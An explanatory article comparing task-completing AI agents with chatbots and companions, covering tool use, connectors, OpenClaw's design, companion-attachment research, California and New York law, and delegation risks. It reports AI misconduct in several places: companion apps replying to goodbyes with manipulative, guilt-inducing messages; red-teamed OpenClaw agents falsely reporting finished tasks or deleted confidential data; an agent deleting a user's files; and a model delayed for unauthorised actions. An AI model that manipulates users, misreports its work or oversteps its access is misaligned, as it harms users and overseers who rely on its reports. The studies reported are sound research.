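# AI agents that act for their users: how they differ from chatbots and companions, and the risks of delegation

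## What separates a task-completing agent from a chatbot and a companion

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal a person gives it, choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools. A person might ask an agent to clear an inbox, renew an insurance policy or arrange a trip, and then leave it to work. The agent reads the person's email and calendar, opens websites, fills in forms, sends messages and, if the person allows it, makes payments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, both launched personal agents for everyday errands in September 2026.

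Most people first met conversational AI as a chatbot that answers questions or a companion that keeps up a personal relationship. An agent can look just like either, since all three usually appear as a text conversation on a phone. The difference is delegation, which means handing over both a task and the authority to decide how to do it. The user is the person the agent acts for. A third party is anyone other than the user and the company providing the agent who is affected by the agent or writes to it, such as a restaurant or a guest who receives an invitation.

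### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. Many current models also accept images. The developer trains the model on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well, and then trains it further to follow instructions. On its own, a model only returns output, so it can write a dinner invitation but cannot send it, and it cannot see the user's calendar unless somebody supplies the contents.

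The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as send an email or open a page. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the details each one needs. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format (the tool for sending mail, plus a recipient, a subject and a body), ordinary software outside the model carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Some tools are very general. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* described a feature that the AI company Anthropic opened for public testing in October 2024. It let Anthropic's Claude model move a cursor and click buttons after receiving screenshots of a user's desktop. With a tool like that, a model can in principle operate almost any program that has an on-screen interface, even if the program wasn't designed for this.

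An agent repeats this step in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software performs it, the result comes back as new input, and the model chooses again. The loop runs until the model produces a final report, reaches a limit or needs an answer from the user. Repeating the step lets the agent adjust when a plan fails. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, told Scientific American that the ability to adapt to an environment "is essential for an agent". If the best flight is full, for example, the agent should check another airline. A fixed script would do this only if someone had written that step in advance. This ability to adapt makes agents useful, but it also means that users cannot know beforehand exactly what an agent will do.

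Engineers call everything around the model the harness, which includes instructions, tools, memory, permissions and checks. The same model can be a chatbot in one harness and an agent in another, so a user can learn little about what a system can do from the model's name alone.

### What the words mean, and where they blur

A chatbot replies to messages and leaves any action to the user. A companion is a conversational system designed or marketed to meet social or emotional needs through a continuing relationship. Replika, for example, is an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner.

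Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of "agent". "In AI, we have, for decades, viewed all systems as agents," the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American, adding that some of them are just very simple. In that broad academic sense, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. This is useful in theory, because one framework covers both thermostats and robots, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to let software manage their email. The magazine's working definition, systems that make decisions and achieve goals with minimal human oversight, is closer to everyday use. But under that definition, the same software would stop being an agent whenever its user switched on more confirmations. Defining an agent by its actions avoids this problem. An agent is then a system in which the model chooses the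 steps and carries them out through tools, however often the user checks in.

Autonomy comes in degrees. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is already making tool calls, although they only fetch information. Another system might draft an email and wait for the user to press send, and a third might send it and report afterwards. Some agents also find the task themselves. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports an example OpenAI gave when it launched its Dots agents, in which an early tester's agent noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. That agent took a lot of initiative in finding the work and very little in finishing it, a difference that a single scale of autonomy would not show.

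### One request, put to all three

Suppose a person asks a chatbot, a companion and a task-completing agent to arrange a dinner for six on Friday for under $300 and invite the guests.

The chatbot might reply with a few restaurants that take groups, calculate that the budget comes to $50 a head, and draft an invitation, but it changes nothing outside the chat window. The person still has to call a restaurant and write to the guests. If the reply is wrong, the first harm is that the person believes something false, and they may discover while making the arrangements that one place closed last year or that $50 leaves nothing for wine.

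A companion is more likely to treat the request as the start of a conversation about the evening. It may ask who is coming, whether the user is nervous about seeing an old friend again, and, a day later, how things went. The maker is selling the conversation and succeeds when the user comes back for more. Harm tends to begin with the user's attachment to the companion, for example when someone comes to rely on it at the expense of their friends.

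The agent checks the calendar, finds a table, reserves it in the user's name, pays a deposit by card if the restaurant wants one, and writes to five people. It also has to settle details the request left open, such as whether $300 includes the tip and which five friends the user had in mind. A user working from a chatbot's suggestions would settle these without much thought. If an agent settles them badly, the harm is money spent or an invitation sent to somebody the user never meant to invite.

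Companies advertise agents with errands much like this one. The examples in Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, include suggesting a menu for a dinner party and recalling friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. Restaurants and booking services do not always welcome agents, though. Resy, a restaurant reservation service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

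| | Chatbot | Companion | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Answers and drafts | Conversation and a sense of company | Completed actions: bookings, payments, sent messages |
| What it can reach | The conversation, and often the web | The conversation and its memory of the user | The accounts, files and websites the user opens to it |
| When it runs | When the user writes | When the user writes, sometimes with messages of its own | For as long as the task lasts, including while the user is away |
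| What its maker wants from it | A useful reply | A lasting relationship | A finished task |
| Where harm first appears | A belief | An attachment | A change in the world |

The biggest practical changes from earlier assistants are in what agents can reach and how long they can run. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things the two agents can access. TechSpot reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and, according to OpenAI, can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A chatbot mostly runs only for the seconds between a question and its answer, while agents can run for much longer. Meta gives each Muse its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the company's data centres, where the agent keeps working after the user closes the app. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent for documents and office projects, can schedule its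 own tasks and work on a project for hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

The last row of the table shows where harm starts, meaning the earliest point at which someone could catch the problem. Bad medical advice from a chatbot can put someone in hospital, but a person has to believe and follow it first. With an agent, the first chance to catch the problem may come only after it has acted. An agent can also mislead its user, for instance by reporting a booking that never went through.

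### One product can do all three jobs

The comparison works well for functions but less well for products, because a product can switch from chatbot to agent within one conversation without any sign on the screen. Dots, for example, are a feature inside ChatGPT, so a person can ask which restaurants are good for groups and, in the next message, ask for a table at one of them.

Muse mixes the functions more thoroughly. Its users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates, Axios reported. Meta compares talking to Muse with messaging another person, and says that Muse remembers what matters to its user and makes suggestions unprompted. The company has also announced the Muse Charm, a strapless smartwatch that lets people see and interact with their animated agent, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026).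 Companions often have a name, a face and a memory, and start conversations themselves. Meta markets Muse as a way of getting things done, so it is not a companion by the definition above, but some users may well treat it as one.

The single label "AI assistant" would be too broad, because safeguards differ by function. A spending limit protects the user of an agent but does nothing for a lonely person talking to a companion. A warning that answers may contain mistakes suits a chatbot, but it is poor protection when an agent has already sent an email. For any product, it is more useful to ask what it is doing at a given moment than which category it belongs to, and in particular whether its next output will take effect without anyone doing anything further.

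### What delegation adds

A chatbot's text does nothing until a person uses it, so the user can correct a suggestion or decide not to act on it. This safeguard exists without anyone having to build it. Delegating to an agent removes the person from most of these decisions. That is why people delegate, since an agent that needed its user to carry out each step would save very little time.

When an agent acts on its own, no one checks its output first. Human checks often miss mistakes anyway, because people paste code they have not read and forward summaries they have not checked. But doing a task by hand is slow, which gives people time to notice a mistake. Someone writing to guests one at a time from a mistaken list may stop at the second name, while an agent with the same list can contact everyone in seconds.

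Mistakes also compound when an agent works alone. Suppose an errand takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors were independent and nothing caught them, the agent would complete the whole errand correctly about 82% of the time (0.98^10). Real agents can do better or worse than this hypothetical figure. An agent reads the result of each action and can repair some errors, such as a phone number that a form rejects. Other errors carry over into later steps. If the agent picks the wrong Friday at the start, it will reserve the wrong evening and invite five people to it, and every later step will look consistent with the earlier ones.

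The worst outcome of delegating a task may also have little to do with the task. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, posted that an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios. A chatbot with no tools could have given her terrible advice about her files, but it could not have deleted them.

Providers respond by requiring the user's involvement at selected points. Meta has Muse check with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. TechSpot reported that OpenAI requires approval for purchases by Dots and leaves password changes to the user. OpenAI also restricts the research that Dots do unasked to tools that can read but cannot send or alter anything. Delegation in current products is therefore partial, because the user hands over the small decisions and keeps a veto over some of the large ones.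 It matters a good deal which decisions the company counts as large.

### From AutoGPT to Muse and Dots

The loop reached a wide audience in 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, with the model setting its own subtasks to reach a goal. It drew great interest from programmers but completed few real tasks, because it tended to get off track or repeat itself.

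Consumer products followed in 2025. OpenAI released Operator in January. It could fill out forms and place orders through a browser running on OpenAI's servers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which it built on Operator. The new product could also connect to accounts such as Gmail, so it could use a person's own messages as well as public websites. OpenAI now labels its launch post for ChatGPT agent outdated.

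OpenClaw, by contrast, was free software that people could run on their own computers. Many were eager to use it, but setting it up took some technical confidence, and Meta saw an opportunity in that. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* describes Muse as a more consumer-friendly version of OpenClaw that users can connect to their Google accounts and their banks. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Only people aged 18 and over can use it, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

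OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later, at first for its more expensive plans. On December 2, 2026, it extended them to subscribers of the $20-a-month Plus plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Individuals had previously needed the $100 Pro plan. Cost had held the company back, since an agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers once. OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models. It says one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as its earlier top model on the harder everyday tasks in its own test, which includes booking classes and ordering groceries. The startup Instinct sells a similar agent.

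The available user numbers are mostly for Muse, and they measure different things. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of those who had created a Muse were using it every day, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). With 10 million accounts, that would be about 2.5 million daily users. Zuckerberg also said that connecting Muse to email and calendars was among its popular uses, which suggests that many people are delegating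 real tasks to it. But these figures don't measure completed errands, and they include any users who only talk to Muse, as they would to a chatbot.

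## How companions are built for attachment, and what changes when an agent has a personality

Muse has much in common with a companion app, but a companion's maker earns its money from the conversation itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) explains that these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when users stay longer. The apps also lose many users over time, so a user's attachment is valuable to the company.

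### The features that sustain a bond

A companion with a stable persona has the same name and temperament every day, which gives users a particular character to return to. Users notice when these traits change. After Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. This kind of bond helps the provider keep users, because a rival can offer a better model but not the same character.

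Memory strengthens the effect. A user who mentioned a sick parent last week doesn't have to explain the situation again, and a follow-up question can feel like concern. A new app would have none of this history, which gives people a reason to keep paying for the old one.

Companion apps also produce messages that express affection, worry or hurt. The model generates these like any other text, but people respond to them as they would to a person and may come to feel that someone is listening. Users who feel cared for have a reason to spend money on the relationship. Five of the six popular apps that De Freitas and colleagues examined sold premium add-ons.

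Some companions message users first, perhaps to ask how a job interview went. A lonely person may welcome company they did not have to ask for. The message also brings back someone who might not have opened the app that day, which gives an app with advertising another chance to show an ad. A subscription app can send the same kind of message to people who have started using it less.

The last feature, resistance to the user's leaving, is the one that researchers have measured most directly.

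### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often end a chat with a companion by saying goodbye, as they would with a person. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share passed 50% in very long conversations. These farewells give an app a clear signal that a user is about to leave, and they are most common among its most engaged users.

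The researchers tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, or describing the character grabbing the user's arm. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

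Flourish's result shows that a companion can let people leave. The audit is weaker evidence that the other companies planned these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. A model playing a possessive boyfriend may produce a clingy goodbye because the role calls for one, though the user receives the same message whether or not the company planned it.

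To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Those who received a neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who received a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A needy reply, in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, led to 0.93 messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it.

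Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the experiment shows that the messages caused people to keep chatting, but only for up to ten extra minutes and with a chatbot they had just met. It does not show that such messages make anyone dependent. It is also unclear whether the tactics are profitable, because in a final experiment they made participants more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

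### Do companions make people lonelier?

Surveys find that people who use companions tend to be lonelier, but they can't easily show which came first. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The sample was 15,925 according to a Russian news report, Век's *Исследование* (2026), and more than 16,000 according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

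At least three-quarters of the companion users in the survey must have had a strong in-person friendship, since only about 7% of all respondents had none. This counts against the idea that companions mainly serve people with no friends. Opinions of the companions varied a lot by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

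*Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes another study, published in Nature Human Behaviour, that found a similar association. The users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, particularly if they had few people to talk to. The blog treats confiding in a machine as the cause, but people in distress also have more to confide, so the same pattern could appear even if companions did no harm.

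Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses a companion. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one that Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia led with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, one group texted with another first-year student they did not know, one chatted daily with a companion that the researchers had made as supportive as possible, and one wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, and apparently no worse.

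Some findings are more favourable. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites work by De Freitas and others in which a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard. The two results may be compatible if a conversation eases loneliness for a while but two weeks of conversations leave a person no better connected. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, mentions a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. The users judged the cause themselves, with no measured comparison, but it would be reckless to ignore the finding.

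*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the view that companions are addictive by nature, although people assigned a companion may differ from those who seek one out.

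The experiment most relevant to agents is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the comparison group, for one day. Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the reduction was still present two weeks after people went back to AI. They also met more people in person during the break. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can reduce human contact even without a persona, by making it unnecessary to ask a friend for help. An agent that takes over whole errands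 could plausibly reduce it further, but the experiment did not test one.

### What California and New York count as a companion

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes one as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions.

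The law leaves out three kinds of system:

- bots that people use only for certain practical purposes, namely customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, and "productivity and analysis related to source information"
- video-game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions

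New York enacted its law, S-3008C, earlier in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's definition refers to a system's ability to retain a user's history and to start unsolicited prompts. California's mentions neither, which makes it slightly broader. New York requires operators to tell every user that they are dealing with AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. California requires the three-hourly reminder only for users the operator knows to be minors. For adults, an operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

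A personal agent might have a name, remember its user and send the first message when a bill is due. It has a natural-language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses. Its name is a human-like feature, and its memory helps it sustain a relationship. California's test does not include sending the first message, although doing so could help show that a relationship exists. New York's definition mentions both memory and unsolicited prompts, and this agent has both.

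In California, the phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" is hard to apply because almost any fluent chatbot can keep a lonely person company for an evening, whatever its maker intended. The provider's best defence is probably the exclusion for bots used only for practical purposes. But one customer may have an agent pay bills while another talks to it every night, and the text does not settle whether the second customer's use would cost the whole product its exclusion. It is also debatable whether booking a restaurant is "productivity and analysis related to source information", which seems to describe office work with documents. The exclusion for speakers wouldn't cover an agent that remembers its user.

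If the law does apply, the provider must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and from July 2027 must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties address the risks of conversation, but none of them limits what an agent may do with the user's email or bank account. Classifying an agent as a companion would therefore leave most of the dangers of delegation unaddressed.

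### Giving an agent a face

Meta and OpenAI have both given their agents characters. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) describes Jolly, Muse's fuzzy mascot with rosy cheeks, and the colourful figures that users can choose for Dots, some in berets or bow ties. Meta has since given Muse a voice and more expressive avatars (*Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). On December 3 it began selling the Muse Charm, which it calls the first device made for the agent (*Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse*, 2026). Both agents can also start a conversation, as a Dot did about the unsent invoice.

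Users may give a likeable agent more access than its reliability warrants. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that consumers may infer from a cute character that the agent is safe and trustworthy, before they have much experience of its work. This early impression matters because users often decide on access only once. A user connects a mailbox on the first day, knowing little about the agent beyond its character, and may never look at the setting again. *Cute AI mascots* (2026) reports a 2024 study in Research in Interactive Marketing, which found that a baby-like appearance led users to form stronger attachments to AI agents and to trust them more. The researchers recommended the technique to marketers.

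Affection could also weaken supervision later. In the goodbye experiment, many people were polite to software they had used for only 15 minutes. A user who has named an agent and grown fond of it might tolerate its mistakes or hesitate to cut off its access. This is a guess based on the same social habits, since nobody in the experiment had an agent to supervise.

OpenAI gives practical reasons for the characters. Names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart in a shared workspace, and animated cues show when an agent is working. Users can also skip the character. A familiar manner may also make it easier to ask an agent what it has done, or to tell it to stop. So far, many people seem hard to win over. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents said they would not share card details with an agent, and only 31% would let one shop for them even if it understood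 their taste.

These reasons support some parts of the design better than others. A user supervising three agents needs to know which is which and whether each is working. A plain label and a progress light would show both, and rosy cheeks don't help with either. Apple chose a plainer design for its new Siri, which its chief executive, John Ternus, called "not designed to be your friend".

### Whether a human-like manner leads people to delegate more

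The closest experimental evidence comes from writing tasks. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* reports a randomised experiment in which 397 people did personal and professional writing with AI systems that varied in how human-like they were. People using the more human-like systems found them more trustworthy, prompted them more often and kept more of the AI's text. They also tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed. This weakens the argument that a friendly manner helps supervision, because people who misjudge how much a system did are less able to check its work.

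Other experiments found the opposite effect on trust, or none. *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment with 900 people in which human-like features reduced trust in an agent that explained itself. In the researchers' laboratory study, with 57 people, the same combination produced the highest trust. They suggest that the difference depends on how closely people pay attention. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) compared users in several countries. In all of them, people attributed more human characteristics to a more human-like chatbot, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

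People can also like an agent more without relying on it more. Georgia Tech describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, then a doctoral student there. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The more human-like they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answer to match, even though people preferred the human-like agents. But following advice is different from handing over a task, and someone who ignores an agent's trivia answers might still let it manage their calendar.

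Two studies suggest that people consider the task as well as the agent when they delegate. Pochampally and An (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 university students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students gave it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to other people. Many regretted actions it took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults and found that those who trusted an agent more also wanted it to automate more, although many still wanted the final say. A mascot can do less damage if users set limits task by task. Connectors often make this harder, because one approval may open an entire mailbox to every later task.

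The experiments give some support to the worry about likeable agents, mostly from the writing study, but they do not show that a human-like manner generally raises trust. They measured outcomes such as ratings, borrowed text and changed answers, which leaves open the most important question here, whether a cute character makes people more likely to connect a bank account.

### The objections about children

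Fairplay, a campaign group for children, objected to the mascots in a statement on September 30, the day after OpenAI unveiled Dots. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reports similar warnings about Muse and the Charm from AI experts and child-safety campaigners. They argue that the toy-like design and always-on microphones create severe risks for children and teenagers. People have compared the Charm to the Tamagotchi, the 1990s keychain pet that children had to feed and look after.

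Meta answers that Muse is a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over, but it did not respond to Sataua's questions about Jolly's design. *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's separate children's app, Waddle World, as a "Tamagotchi-style" game of raising a pet. Meta can fairly say it makes different products for different ages, but the campaigners object to the resemblance between a children's pet game and an adult's agent. A child who sees a parent's Charm also won't know about the age limit.

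Even if Muse counts as a companion chatbot under California's SB 243, the law's extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. A teenager who gets around the age limit by signing up as an adult would not get a reminder every three hours to take a break, or the safeguards against sexual content, unless Meta found out their age.

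## How a delegated task runs across several services

An agent's name and mascot don't affect how it does an errand, and most of the errand happens out of the user's sight. The dinner for six is a small enough job to follow from start to finish.

### The dinner errand, step by step

The user types one sentence, asking for a dinner for six on Friday for under $300, with invitations to the guests. The harness adds the provider's standing instructions, a description of every tool the agent has, and facts the agent saved from earlier conversations, such as a friend called Priya being allergic to nuts. All of this text is the model's context, which is everything it has to go on when it produces its next output. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the harness supplies the context again each time, with the latest result added at the end. The user sees only their own sentence, so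 if the note about Priya is out of date, nothing on the screen shows that the agent is relying on it.

The model then works out which steps depend on others. It cannot write invitations without an address, or book a table before it knows that the evening is free. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of organising the steps. An agent can write a complete plan and then follow it, or it can alternate between a little reasoning and a single action. A complete plan lets the user make corrections before the agent acts. Alternating handles surprises better, but the agent may never have a full plan to show, and the user may see only a line such as "checking your calendar".

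The agent's first tool call retrieves Friday's events from the calendar service, which returns one entry, a dentist's appointment at 5:30. The model then chooses 7:30 for dinner. The user may see that the agent checked the calendar, but probably not how it chose the time.

Next the agent tries to book an Italian restaurant, which offers tables at 6:00 or 9:15. The first is too close to the dentist appointment and the second is very late, so the agent finds a 7:30 table at another restaurant that charges $46 a head. Six meals come to $276, which is under the limit, but a 20% tip would bring the bill to about $331. By booking, the agent has decided that the budget does not include the tip. The user sees a restaurant and a time, and may never learn that the agent made this decision or rejected another restaurant.

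The agent then looks up five addresses and writes the invitations. Muse would stop here for approval, so its user could read the message and the list of recipients before the invitations were sent. The preview would not show that the contacts include two people called Sam and that the agent had picked one of them.

Finally, the model reports that it has booked the table and invited everyone. The model generates this report from its context, and it can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and free use of a computer, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An email from the restaurant is therefore better evidence of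 a booking than the agent's summary. Meta says that Muse gives its user a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, though the user has to open it.

### Programming interfaces and browsers

The agent needed different kinds of access to the calendar and the restaurant. The calendar has an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other software can use. The agent sends a request in a fixed format and gets back either the data or an explicit error.

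Every service designs its own API, so connecting ten agents to a hundred services could take a thousand separate adapters. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, reduces this work. Each service needs one small program, called a server, that lists the available tools, describes each in plain language and specifies the inputs it needs. Any agent that supports the standard can use this list, so ten agents and a hundred services need about 110 pieces of software. The model chooses tools partly from their descriptions, so a vague description can lead it to choose the wrong one.

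Many restaurants have no API that an agent can use, so the agent works through the website in a browser, reading screenshots or text extracted from the page. A booking that would take one API call might take twenty steps this way, and the agent can go wrong at any of them, for example when a date picker opens on the wrong month. It also has to judge from the page whether the booking went through. However, a browser can reach almost any site, and the user can watch and follow what the agent does.

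### Connectors, tokens and stored logins

A connector links an agent to an outside account. When a user connects a calendar, the agent's app usually sends them to the calendar company's sign-in page, which lists the permissions the app would get. If the user agrees, the company issues an access token, a long string of characters that the harness attaches to each later request. The agent never receives the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password. Tokens often expire within hours, but the app can usually renew them automatically, so the access may last until the user remembers to withdraw it.

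Each token has a permission scope, the set of actions it allows. Shapira and colleagues give the example of read-only access to Google Calendar. An agent with that token can find a free evening, but if it tries to add the dinner, Google's server rejects the request. The server does this regardless of how the model behaves, so a scope is more reliable than an instruction not to change anything. Meta similarly lets Muse's users choose whether the agent can only read their email or also send messages.

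Scopes usually cover kinds of action, not purposes. A user can let an agent read mail but can't limit it to the mail about Friday's dinner. While looking for Priya's address, the agent could also open a letter from a hospital.

Stored logins give the user even less control over what an agent can do. If a site has no connector, the user can save a password and the harness will fill it in on the sign-in page. Meta says Muse can use saved credentials without seeing them, which should stop the model from revealing a password in a message. But once signed in, an agent can generally do whatever the account holder could, such as changing the delivery address or closing the account, unless another check stops it.

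### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can study how it works. Wang and colleagues report that it was released in November 2025 and has received more than 330,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Its central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously and stays connected to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and to whichever language model the user has chosen. When a message arrives, the gateway checks its source and routes it to the right conversation. Another component, the runtime, then carries out the task using files, a browser and the computer's command line. Users can add skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs, from a public marketplace. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability.

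OpenClaw keeps an agent's character and standing instructions in ordinary text files. On first launch, the user names the agent and gives it a personality in a set-up conversation, which also records some basic facts about the user. The harness adds the resulting files, such as SOUL.md and USER.md, to the model's context on every turn. OpenClaw also has a file for long-term memories, a log for each day, and a tool for searching them.

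The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own operating instructions. This is convenient because a user who hates loud restaurants has to mention it only once, but it also makes mistakes last. If the agent wrongly records $300 as the user's normal budget, it will plan every later dinner from that figure until someone corrects the file. Anything a stranger manages to get saved there will also affect later tasks until someone removes it.

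An OpenClaw agent can also start work without a message from anyone. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation page, the gateway wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the user connects to the model through an Anthropic login. The agent reads a checklist, which might include looking for urgent email, and acts on it. The default prompt includes an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. Without that instruction, the agent might find the dinner in its history and send the invitations again.

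Users may not notice these check-ins. By default, OpenClaw sends nothing to an outside app afterwards, and its chat history hides the prompt and any reply saying that nothing needs attention, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. An agent could look through someone's inbox 48 times a day without the user seeing any sign of it. The check-ins could also become expensive, because OpenClaw estimates that the conversation history takes up about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per check-in, or 4.8 million a day. Running each check-in as a separate session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but the agent then has no earlier conversation to consult.

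Users can schedule jobs for fixed times, such as a briefing at seven every morning or a check on Thursday that all five guests have replied.

Shapira and colleagues found the agents less independent in practice than these features suggest. The agents very rarely used check-ins or scheduled jobs to set themselves further work, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, although an update in February 2026 fixed part of the problem. The agents ran on two models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may need less prompting. In September, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over concerns about its behaviour. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

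### Long histories and sub-agents

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Browsing uses up this space quickly because the pages an agent views become part of its history. When the history nears the limit, the harness compresses it, typically by having a model replace the older part with a summary.

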